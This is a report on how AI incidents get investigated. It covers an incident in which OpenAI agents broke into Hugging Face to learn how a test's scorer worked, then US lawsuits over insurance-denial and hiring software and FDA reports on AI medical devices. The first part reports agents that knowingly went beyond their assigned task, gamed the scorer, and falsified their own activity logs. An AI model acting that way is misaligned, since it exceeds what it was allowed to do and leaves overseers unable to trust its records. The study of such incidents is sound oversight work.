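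Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. After another alert on July 19, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on July 20 they told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible. The warning came a week after the last intrusion, compared with 83 days in the Medicare case, but Hugging Face had already cut off the agents' access.

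OpenAI also invited outsiders to examine the agents' behaviour. Two researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their access, methods and limits in unusual detail.

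The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had been given impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that the intended method cannot work on 30–40% of the target programs. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the impossible tasks and the poorly isolated package service were contextual factors, and joining the attack was an error of decision-making.

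### How much the outside researchers could see

Wijk and colleagues had the messages and about 1,300 activity logs with the agents' unedited reasoning, which are two of the things Ezell and colleagues ask for. Wijk's team also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. However, the team could not replay the main model's part in the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. The logs also lacked times for individual actions, so the team had to reconstruct those times.

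Information on system factors was limited too. OpenAI removed some details of the main model's training from the published report. An OpenAI researcher suggested that training to collaborate with other agents might explain why the agents took requests from one another, but this question was outside the inquiry's scope.

OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 logs, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can miss agents that took part in less obvious ways. When the researchers pointed this out, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 logs from a broader search. The researchers then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them. They concluded from this check that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. Any outside investigator who depends on a company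 for records could use the same check.

The agents' logs were not completely reliable. The agents had looked for ways to alter their own records because they expected the scorer to read them. In about 7% of the logs, an agent had made the record show a different command from the one it ran. The cases found were small experiments and easy to spot, but the researchers could not rule out better-hidden changes. Ezell and colleagues treat the activity log as central evidence, so developers need to store it where the agent cannot change it.

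The logs were too long for three people to read, so the researchers gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early draft of a chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were examining. The researchers checked what they could but say they might not have noticed if the model had deceived them.

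OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. The agreed period began on June 26, but nearly all the logs dated from July 7 or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as July 7 to 13. The researchers agreed not to examine the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, although the researchers state that every removal important to their conclusions is noted in the text.

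METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to do the analysis. The researchers disclose that, while drafting, they considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say this affected some of their judgements about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

### Similar incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere

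According to METR, Anthropic has reported similar incidents, in which agents escaped from isolated test environments to cheat on tasks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other cases across all the major AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic later disclosed comparable incidents outside Australia, and PM&C's reviewers took these disclosures as a sign that more incidents were likely.

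Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames recent failures at AI companies on badly built test environments, a problem that long-established security standards could have prevented. At OpenAI, however, the agents had also recognised that their attack was outside their task. A proper barrier would have kept them off the internet whatever they decided, but the same behaviour could cause harm in a hospital or bank, where an agent needs access to real systems to do its job.

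### Self-investigation and outside inquiry

A developer has the complete records and staff who know how the system works. OpenAI's account of the warnings its staff missed is valuable because METR had agreed not to examine that subject, and fairly credible because it embarrasses the company. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This claim is more convenient for the company, and METR's inquiry did not cover it.

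Outsiders have less reason to protect the company, but so far they have seen only what it chose to show them. Platformer notes that OpenAI gave the researchers access voluntarily and did not have to publish so much detail. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that AI companies now decide how, when and what to report. The SEC, by contrast, did not need Knight's permission to obtain its files.

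A legal duty to report an incident does not guarantee an outside investigation either. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under EU law. But the EU's rules do not require an independent external investigation, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by the research organisation GovAI. GovAI finds that the voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons, but that their limited scope left important questions open.

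### Proposals for an investigation board

According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically. It also wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations. The proposal would make outside investigations more regular, but it would not by itself give researchers a right to see the companies' records.

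A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning*, the version of METR's report on the forum LessWrong, proposed going further, with a neutral investigator that has the access of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and full control over what it publishes. The reader added that if companies did not agree to this, legislators should consider imposing it for incidents above a certain severity. The NTSB investigates air crashes and other transport accidents in the United States. It can demand evidence and publishes its findings on the cause, but it does not regulate or fine airlines.

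An AI board with similar powers could have chosen its own questions about the Hugging Face incident, including how the main model's training contributed and why staff let the tests continue. It could also collect evidence from several organisations. For example, if an agent in a hospital ordered the wrong drug, the developer might have the model's records, the hospital might have the patient's file, and a pharmacy might have the final order.

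Such a board would face problems that are less severe in transport. Wreckage usually survives a crash, but a company may delete an agent's logs within weeks, so the board would need a rule requiring companies to keep them. It would also need experts, and Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may have too few. Because much of the evidence would be confidential, the researchers suggest releasing part of the data or publishing regular reports on trends.

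A voluntary inquiry can also start quickly. METR's researchers were in OpenAI's offices on the day the two organizations reached their agreement, 16 days after the last intrusion at Hugging Face. A board might take longer if a company challenged its demands in court, and companies might share less information informally once they expected a compulsory investigation.

Legislators would also have to decide which incidents the board should investigate. A threshold based only on damage would probably exclude the Medicare breach, which apparently exposed no patient's records. Yet the Australian reviewers considered the breach important mainly because it showed how poorly prepared the government was for more capable AI systems.

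## Court cases over insurance denials and job rejections

American judges can already order a company to hand over its records, a power that an AI investigation board would also need. Patients whose insurers stopped paying for their care and job applicants whom employers turned down have sued over the software involved. But a court answers only the legal question that the parties put to it. In the best-known insurance case, the question is whether the insurer kept a promise in its policy documents, which a judge could decide without learning how accurate the software was.

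### What a lawsuit can show

A civil case in the United States starts with a complaint, which sets out what the plaintiffs believe happened, often before they have seen any of the defendant's records. The defendant usually asks the judge to dismiss the case. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, calls this motion a legal "So what?", because the defendant argues that it would have broken no law even if every allegation were true. The judge therefore assumes the allegations are true and checks only whether they make a valid claim. When journalists report that an AI bias claim can go ahead, the judge has usually not yet weighed any evidence of bias.

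If the case survives, discovery begins. Each side must give the other relevant documents and answer written questions, and witnesses testify under oath. Lawyers can obtain internal emails and training manuals that a company would not normally publish. However, companies can withhold many communications with their lawyers, judges often keep business records confidential, and the public mostly sees the extracts that one side chose to quote.

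Most cases are dismissed or settled before a judge or jury weighs both sides' evidence and decides what happened. An early ruling on the law can still matter to thousands of companies because it clarifies what would be illegal, but it doesn't establish what a particular program did.

The number of lawsuits is also a poor guide to the number of harms. A patient whose coverage ends receives a notice and can appeal, which creates written records, but a rejected job applicant usually gets a form email and can't tell whether a recruiter, a simple filter or an AI model made the decision.

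### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, patients and families say that UnitedHealth used software to cut off care after a hospital stay. The case concerns Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide government-funded health benefits, mainly to older Americans. Most of the dispute is about care in skilled nursing facilities, where patients receive daily nursing or rehabilitation.

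The software, nH Predict, belongs to naviHealth, which began managing this care for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019 and became part of UnitedHealth in 2020. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the tool as a planning aid. It uses past cases to estimate how long a patient will stay in the facility, how much therapy they will receive and how much ability they will regain. It also estimates their risk of returning to hospital and the help they will need after leaving. nH Predict only produces estimates, so it is not an AI agent.

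Suppose the tool estimates that a woman with a broken hip will stay in a facility for 16 days. The company says a care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the estimate to arrange help at home and to decide when to check whether she still needs the facility. The plaintiffs say the estimate in practice determines when UnitedHealth stops paying, even if she still cannot walk.

The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) alleges that UnitedHealth disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the tool's recommendations. It also alleges that the company stopped covering Lokken's care after about 19 days and Darlene Buckner's after about 8, and refused to cover any such care for William Hull. Some plaintiffs paid up to $70,000 to continue their care, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit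 alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). The newspaper adds that the original complaint took the claim about discipline from an investigation by the news site Stat, so the plaintiffs needed the company's personnel records to prove it.

UnitedHealth replies that coordinators can approve care but cannot deny it. It says they refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 physician medical directors, who apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict. The company supports this with declarations from its own staff, which are better evidence than a press statement but still come from one side.

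The company also acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review a patient's need for care. The tool could therefore affect denials even if no doctor looked at its estimates. A patient first reviewed on day 12 can lose coverage at least eight days earlier than a similar patient first reviewed on day 20. An investigator would need to compare the tool's estimates with the review and denial dates to measure this effect.

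### The rulings in Lokken

On February 13, 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the contractual duty of good faith continue. UnitedHealth's coverage documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions, and the plaintiffs say that software made them instead. The judge also excused the plaintiffs from finishing Medicare's appeals process first, because he found that they had suffered irreparable injury and further appeals would be futile. In June 2025, he confirmed that the remaining claims covered only breaches of the coverage documents.

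The case against UnitedHealth is narrower than most descriptions of it because it depends on whether nH Predict replaced doctors in making decisions. If the tool replaced them, UnitedHealth could be in breach even if every estimate was accurate. The company could also win despite many medically wrong decisions if doctors made them.

By February 2026 UnitedHealth had given the plaintiffs more than 5,500 documents, but it objected to handing over others, including material on the tool's design and on the company's purchase of naviHealth. It called the plaintiffs' requests a "fishing expedition". On March 9 a magistrate judge largely sided with the plaintiffs in the dispute over documents, according to *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a summary of the order by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

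UnitedHealth had to produce documents about nH Predict, projections of how much naviHealth would save on claims, and material about government investigations and its internal AI review board. It also had to provide performance reviews and pay data for coordinators and medical directors, and identify the staff involved in denying coverage to 300 potential class members. Some of the records go back to January 2017, well before the tool came into use, so that the plaintiffs can compare the company's practices before and after.

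These records could settle some factual disputes. Performance reviews might show whether managers punished staff for exceeding the estimates, and the savings projections might show whether UnitedHealth expected to pay for fewer days of care. However, ArentFox Schiff notes that the discovery material will not be public. Outsiders may learn what it contains only if the parties quote it in later filings or at trial.

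When the court ordered the older records, it cited an October 2024 report from a Senate subcommittee. According to the plaintiffs' quotation of the report, UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. The increase coincided with the arrival of naviHealth and its software, but naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, and the pandemic changed which patients needed this care. It is not possible to tell from these figures alone how much of the increase was due to nH Predict, or how many of the additional denials were wrong.

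### The alleged 90% error rate

In their original complaint, the plaintiffs put nH Predict's error rate at 90% on the grounds that more than 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed. They also alleged that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. In their 2026 motion, they cited a lower success rate of over 80% for appeals against denials of prior authorisation (the insurer's approval before care begins).

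The share of patients who appeal varies by type of insurance and type of decision. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that patients in Medicare Advantage plans appealed about 10% of prior-authorisation denials in 2022, and about 83% of these appeals succeeded at least in part. The table applies both pairs of figures to an imaginary insurer that issues 100,000 denials.

| | 0.2% appealed, 90% of appeals succeed | 10% appealed, 83% of appeals succeed |
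|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 200 | 10,000 |
| Denials reversed | 180 | 8,300 |
| Denials nobody appealed | 99,800 | 90,000 |
| Share wrong if every unappealed denial was right | 0.18% | 8.3% |
| Share wrong if every unappealed denial was wrong | 99.98% | 98.3% |

The complaint's figures are consistent with almost any share of wrongful denials. The share would be 90% only if the 200 appealed denials were typical of all 100,000. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case the remaining denials would contain a smaller share of errors. But a frail patient with a strong case may be too ill to appeal, or the family may pay for the care themselves. Some reversals result from new medical records that the insurer had not seen, so a successful appeal does not always mean the first decision was careless.

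If an insurer reverses nine out of ten denials that are appealed, it still has good reason to check the ones that nobody appealed. Independent doctors could review a random sample of 400 unappealed denials. If they judged 100 of them wrong, the share of wrong denials among all unappealed ones would probably be between 21% and 29%.

Even a reliable figure for wrongful denials would not measure nH Predict's own error, which is the difference between the stay it estimated and the stay the patient turned out to need, such as 16 days versus 24. Calculating wrongful denials as a share of all the insurer's decisions would also require counting approvals. For example, if UnitedHealth denied 227 of 1,000 requests and half of those denials were wrong, about 11% of its decisions would be wrongful denials. The published appeal figures also concern prior authorisation, while most of the named plaintiffs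 lost coverage during a stay that UnitedHealth had already approved.

The plaintiffs plausibly claim that doctors' review became a formality. They have not yet proved that nH Predict's estimates controlled the decisions, and the 90% figure is weak evidence of this.

### Cigna's bulk denials

A similar case against Cigna, another large US insurer, involves simpler software. Its PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", checks the test or treatment on a claim against the diagnoses for which Cigna covers it. If they do not match, the system flags the claim for denial, and a company doctor signs off. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, from internal records, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

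Patients sued in California that July in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. They argue that their plans promised a medical director's judgment and that nobody can exercise that judgment in about a second. Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple sorting tool that doesn't use AI and that it speeds up payments to doctors. The company also said the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. Patients may still receive an unexpected bill. In March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue, partly because the plans' wording required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary.

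An average review time of 1.2 seconds is strong evidence that doctors did not read patients' files, but it doesn't show how many denials were wrong. If the codes clearly rule out coverage, a doctor might reach the same decision after ten minutes. The average doesn't identify the cases that matter, in which reading the file would have changed the decision.

### An explicit age rule at iTutorGroup

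Employment discrimination is easiest to prove when someone programmed the software to discriminate. In May 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, sued iTutorGroup, which hired online tutors to teach English to students in China. The EEOC alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that the software turned away more than 200 qualified applicants in the United States.

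One applicant exposed the age rule by resubmitting her rejected application with a more recent date of birth. This time, the company offered her an interview. Because nothing else in the application had changed, the age rule was the obvious explanation for the rejection.

iTutorGroup settled in August 2023 for $365,000, an average of less than $1,830 for each rejected applicant. It also agreed to train staff and adopt new policies, and to let the rejected applicants apply again. The company denied wrongdoing, and no court ruled on the facts. The alleged failure was a human decision that simple software carried out, so the case says little about biases that a model might learn from data.

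Two applications that differ only in date of birth can expose a fixed age limit, but they would reveal much less about a tool that never receives a date of birth and gives weight to graduation years or gaps in employment. For such a tool, lawyers usually have to compare the results for whole groups of applicants.

### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

US law treats iTutorGroup's alleged rule as intentional discrimination. It also prohibits some practices that have a disparate impact, meaning that they appear neutral but disadvantage a legally protected group. The plaintiff must show that a specific practice caused a significant disparity, but need not prove that anyone intended it. Under Title VII, the main federal law against race and sex discrimination at work, the employer can win by showing that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. For example, a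 lifting test that fewer women than men pass may be lawful if the job involves heavy lifting.

In 1978, federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for spotting such disparities. Under this four-fifths rule, they generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. Suppose screening software advances 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women. The women's rate, 21%, is 70% of the men's rate, 30%, which is below the threshold. The software would have to advance at least 240 women to meet it.

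The four-fifths rule can mislead when groups are very small or very large. If a company advances five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.60 and the company fails, but advancing two more women would close the gap, and chance could easily explain it. If a platform advances 30% of 100,000 men and 27% of 100,000 women, the ratio is 0.90 and the platform passes, but 3,000 fewer women advance, a difference that would almost never arise by chance. Courts therefore also consider statistical tests. The 1978 guidelines do not cover age or disability, although both are central to the largest case about hiring software.

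### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's platform and got none of them. He alleged that Workday's screening tools disadvantaged applicants because of race, age and disability.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) recounts some of the rejections. Mobley sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. Hewlett Packard turned him down for a job that he said had the same requirements as the work he was already doing there as a contractor. His CV listed his graduation year and a degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black men's college, so software could have inferred his approximate age and race.

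Judge Rita Lin found Mobley's allegations against Workday sufficient for a claim of disparate impact. The number of rejections mattered because they came from many employers across many industries, with Workday as the common factor. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had given no facts suggesting that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate, and knowing that a tool disadvantages a group does not amount to intent.

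A rejection within an hour, in the middle of the night, suggests automation, but the automation could be an employer's own filter, such as one that rejects everyone without a particular licence. Mobley's one hundred rejections in a row suggest that he did worse than average, but they don't show why. The plaintiffs, citing testimony from a Workday witness, say that people submitted more than 356 million applications through the platform in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. If each of Mobley's applications had independently had that average chance, the probability that he would receive no offers would have been roughly 1 in 2,700. If the chance was 2% per application, it would have been about 1 in 8.

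### When a vendor is the employer's agent

US discrimination law applies to employers, employment agencies and "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that it was only a software vendor, not any of these. In July 2024 Lin ruled that a vendor can count as an employer's agent if employers delegate a traditional part of hiring to it, such as rejecting candidates. An agent in this legal sense is anyone who acts on behalf of another, so the ruling does not mean that Workday's tools are AI agents.

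Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and discards everyone over 40, the maker has taken no part in the decision. Workday allegedly did take part, through tools that recommended some candidates and rejected others. Lin rejected a separate theory that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself and Workday had not looked for candidates.

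At the hearing, Lin gave the example of a vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer agreed that employers could be sued for intentional discrimination only if they knew about the screening. If they didn't know and the vendor was not liable either, nobody would be. Lin concluded that the law on agents existed to close this gap. The EEOC had filed a brief supporting Mobley, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

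The court decided who could be liable if the allegations were true. It did not find that employers had handed these decisions to Workday, and the company denies that they had.

### The 2025 collective

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, in which people with similar claims can choose to join a single case. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". To qualify, applicants must show that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them and did not recommend hiring them. In addition, either the employer must have received that result or Workday must have rejected the application automatically.

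Who belongs to the collective depends on details that outsiders cannot see. For example, the Candidate Skills Match feature compares an application with a job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", unless the result is pending or it cannot produce a score. An applicant rated "low" could belong to the collective. Lin left the parties to work out whether "good" and "fair" also count as a denied recommendation. An applicant whom the software rejected only under criteria the employer chose does not belong, because in that case Workday is no different from the maker of a spreadsheet.

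Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard at this stage as a "low bar". The only immediate effect was that potential members would be notified of the case. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period, so the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. That figure counts all rejections on the platform, including those by human recruiters and those at employers that never turned on the AI features, but some later reports used it to suggest the scale of the alleged discrimination.

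Workday also argued that its tools might affect applicants differently at different employers. Such differences are a serious problem when measuring bias, because combined results can hide them. If one employer advances 50% of younger applicants and 30% of older ones, and another of the same size does the reverse, the combined rates are equal even though older applicants do badly at the first employer. Lin did not consider such differences an obstacle at this stage, because the plaintiffs were challenging one recommendation system and could try to prove its overall effect with statistics.

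She also held that members did not have to show they would have got the job. For a court order stopping the practice, it was enough that they had to compete on unequal terms and intended to apply again through Workday. Damages would require more and could depend on each person's qualifications.

### The 2026 rulings

By 2026 three other people had joined Mobley as named plaintiffs, and the case included claims of sex discrimination. The rulings that year determined which laws applied and which evidence the plaintiffs could see.

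On May 29 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data, which was privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). A few weeks later Workday told the press that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The plaintiffs cannot check that statement against the privileged data, so they have to build their own analysis from applicants' records. The privilege may encourage companies to test their tools, since the results are less likely to be used against them, but it also keeps what may be the best evidence from the court.

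On June 22 Lin ruled that California's Fair Employment and Housing Act could apply to applicants outside the state who were seeking jobs elsewhere, which Workday had disputed. She based this on the plaintiffs' allegation that Workday designed, ran and controlled the tools from its headquarters in California. Workday did not challenge that description, according to HR Dive. The ruling also means Workday can be directly liable for its own conduct even if its customers are not, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood. A company based in California could therefore face claims under the state's law from applicants across the country.

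Lin also allowed one plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, to argue that the tools used signs of illness, such as medical leave, as a proxy for disability. She dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission, so she did not rule on whether that discrimination occurred.

In July, Judge Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Federal appeals courts in two other regions have held that only existing employees can bring such claims. A higher court could therefore reject the federal age claim on legal grounds, regardless of the evidence about the software.

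### Workday's defence

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to let the case proceed as a class action. They argue that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, so it learns to prefer people who resemble current staff (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Workday disputes this, saying that its tools assess qualifications and that its customers control how they sort and reject applicants.

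Workday filed its opposition on November 10 and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that the case concerns three features, which two companies built using different training data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on. Candidate Skills Match and Spotlight rate applications against a job, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters.

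Workday argues that there is "no evidence" that its AI scored or screened the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the age collective. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the discovery data did not include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. In 2025 Lin suggested estimating age from graduation years or work history. Without some such estimate, the plaintiffs cannot show that older applicants were selected at a lower rate than younger ones, as their claim requires.

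Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had turned on one of the features and at nearly 500 that had not. This weakens any argument that relies on the rejections alone. But it is not good evidence that the features are harmless, because people who join such a case were mostly rejected everywhere. A better test would be whether the gap in outcomes between older and younger people, among all applicants, widened after an employer turned a feature on.

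Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. She will decide whether the plaintiffs can sue as a group, not whether the tools discriminate. If she rules against them, the claims could continue individually, but few applicants could afford experts to analyse the software. The plaintiffs have established that a vendor can be liable under US discrimination law, but they have not proved their allegation that Workday's scoring system ranks equally qualified people lower because of traits linked to race, sex, age or disability. Experiments have found such bias in some models, but they did not test Workday's tools on these applicants.

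### Eightfold and credit-reporting law

In January 2026, job applicants Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, a company that rates candidates for large employers, in a California state court. They argue that its ratings are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law that covers background checks for employment as well as credit. This claim does not require them to prove that Eightfold's software is biased.

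If the law applies, an employer must tell applicants about the report and get their permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, it must give that person a copy, and the applicant can dispute errors with the company that compiled it. The plaintiffs say they received none of these protections. They allege that Eightfold gathers information about candidates from sources such as social media profiles and online activity, and scores them from zero to five on how well they fit a job. Eightfold denies scraping social media and says it uses data that candidates choose to share or that its customers provide.

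The plaintiffs have to show that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency and not just a supplier of software that employers use to analyse their own applications. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said in October 2024 that the law can cover algorithmic hiring scores, but withdrew that guidance in May 2025. A court can award $100 to $1,000 per person for wilful violations without proof of financial loss, which would total $100 million to $1 billion for a million applicants.

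The plaintiffs allege secrecy, which is easier to prove than bias. Even a complete victory would not show that any score was wrong or unfair, but it would entitle applicants to see their reports, which they could use to prove that the software had scored them. According to Workday, most of the 15,000 people in Mobley's age collective cannot prove that its software scored them.

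## Injury reports on AI-enabled medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer that learns its medical device may have contributed to a death or serious injury must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), even if no one sues. The FDA publishes these reports in the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. The AI-enabled devices in it mostly analyse images or measurements and leave the next step to a person, so they are not AI agents.

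### How the register works

The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* set these deadlines, which run from the day the reporter becomes aware of the event:

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to contribute to one if it happened again | FDA | 30 days |
| Manufacturer | An event that needs urgent action to protect public health, or that the FDA has designated | FDA | 5 working days |
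| Importer | A death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer | 30 days |
| Hospital, nursing home or similar facility | A death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital, nursing home or similar facility | A serious injury | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

Hospitals do not have to report malfunctions, and doctors' offices do not have to report anything. Doctors and patients can file voluntary reports, but more than 95% of reports come from the device's manufacturer, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

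A report classifies the event as a malfunction, an injury or a death. It includes the date, the place, the reporter's occupation, standard codes for the type of problem, and a written description. According to the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*, the agency receives over two million reports a year, and a report is not in itself evidence that the device caused the harm. The manufacturer has to report when its device "may have" contributed, so it often files before anyone knows the cause. Many events are never reported, and some are reported more than once.

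Reports also arrive late. A study of 4.4 million reports from 2019 to 2022 found that manufacturers filed only 71% on time, according to MedTech Dive. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% were late for high-risk devices, compared with 6.9% for low-risk devices (BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*).

Some companies file summary reports that each cover several events. Kenner (2026) writes in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* that the FDA said it had ended an earlier version of this practice in 2019 but continued to allow it through unpublished exemptions. In a study Kenner describes, 11% of the summary reports were wrongly listed as covering a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events uncounted.

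### The TruDi navigation system

TruDi shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to the system, which had been on the market for about three years. Until then the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. The FDA has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026).

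The later reports describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these cases, TruDi had allegedly given the surgeon the wrong position for an instrument. Cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two other patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

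Both stroke patients have sued in Texas. Erin Ralph, who had surgery in June 2022, alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon. Donna Fernihough, who had surgery in May 2023, alleges that Acclarent rushed the AI to market and aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed TruDi. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the injuries and TruDi or its AI. According to Integra, the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi at the time. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and a court order keeps some of the supporting material confidential.

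Acclarent has said the AI identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. Most of the injury reports concern the position of an instrument, which any navigation system has to show, with or without AI. An investigator would therefore need to find out whether the new software affected the displayed position. The two operations involved the same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, as well as the same device.

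### The missing denominator

The number of reports on TruDi rose from fewer than 3 a year to about 25. Finding out whether the system became more dangerous also requires knowing how often surgeons used it, which MAUDE does not record. The table combines the real counts of reports and injuries with invented numbers of operations, such as 4,000 with TruDi before the change.

| Period | Operations (invented) | Reports per 1,000 operations | Injuries per 1,000 operations |
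|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 4,000 | 2 | 0.25 |
| After AI, modest growth | 20,000 | 5 | 0.5 |
| After AI, strong growth | 50,000 | 2 | 0.2 |
| After AI, very strong growth | 100,000 | 1 | 0.1 |

The 100 reports could mean that the rate per operation more than doubled, stayed the same or halved. It rose only if surgeons performed fewer than 12.5 times as many operations after the change as before it.

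Even knowing the true number of operations would leave some doubt. If news of the lawsuits made hospitals and patients twice as likely to report problems, reports would double without any change in the device. The earlier injury rate is also based on a single injury, and chance alone could easily produce just one in a period that averages three over the long run.

Researchers can sometimes get a denominator from the manufacturer. For example, *Real-World Medical Device Reports of SpaceOAR Hydrogel Spacer*, a study of a gel implant that does not use AI, combined MAUDE reports with the company's yearly US sales figures.

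Even if the rate rose, the AI would be only one possible cause. The update may have changed other parts of the software, or less experienced surgeons may have started using TruDi. A better test would compare hospitals with and without the update over the same months.

### What the reports on AI devices contain

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examines 823 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2010 to 2023 and the 943 MAUDE reports linked to them. Two products, a system that identifies microbes in laboratory samples and DarioHealth's blood glucose meter, account for 594 of these reports (63%). The paper also states that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports. This is hard to reconcile with its breakdown, in which the four largest product types make up 82%.

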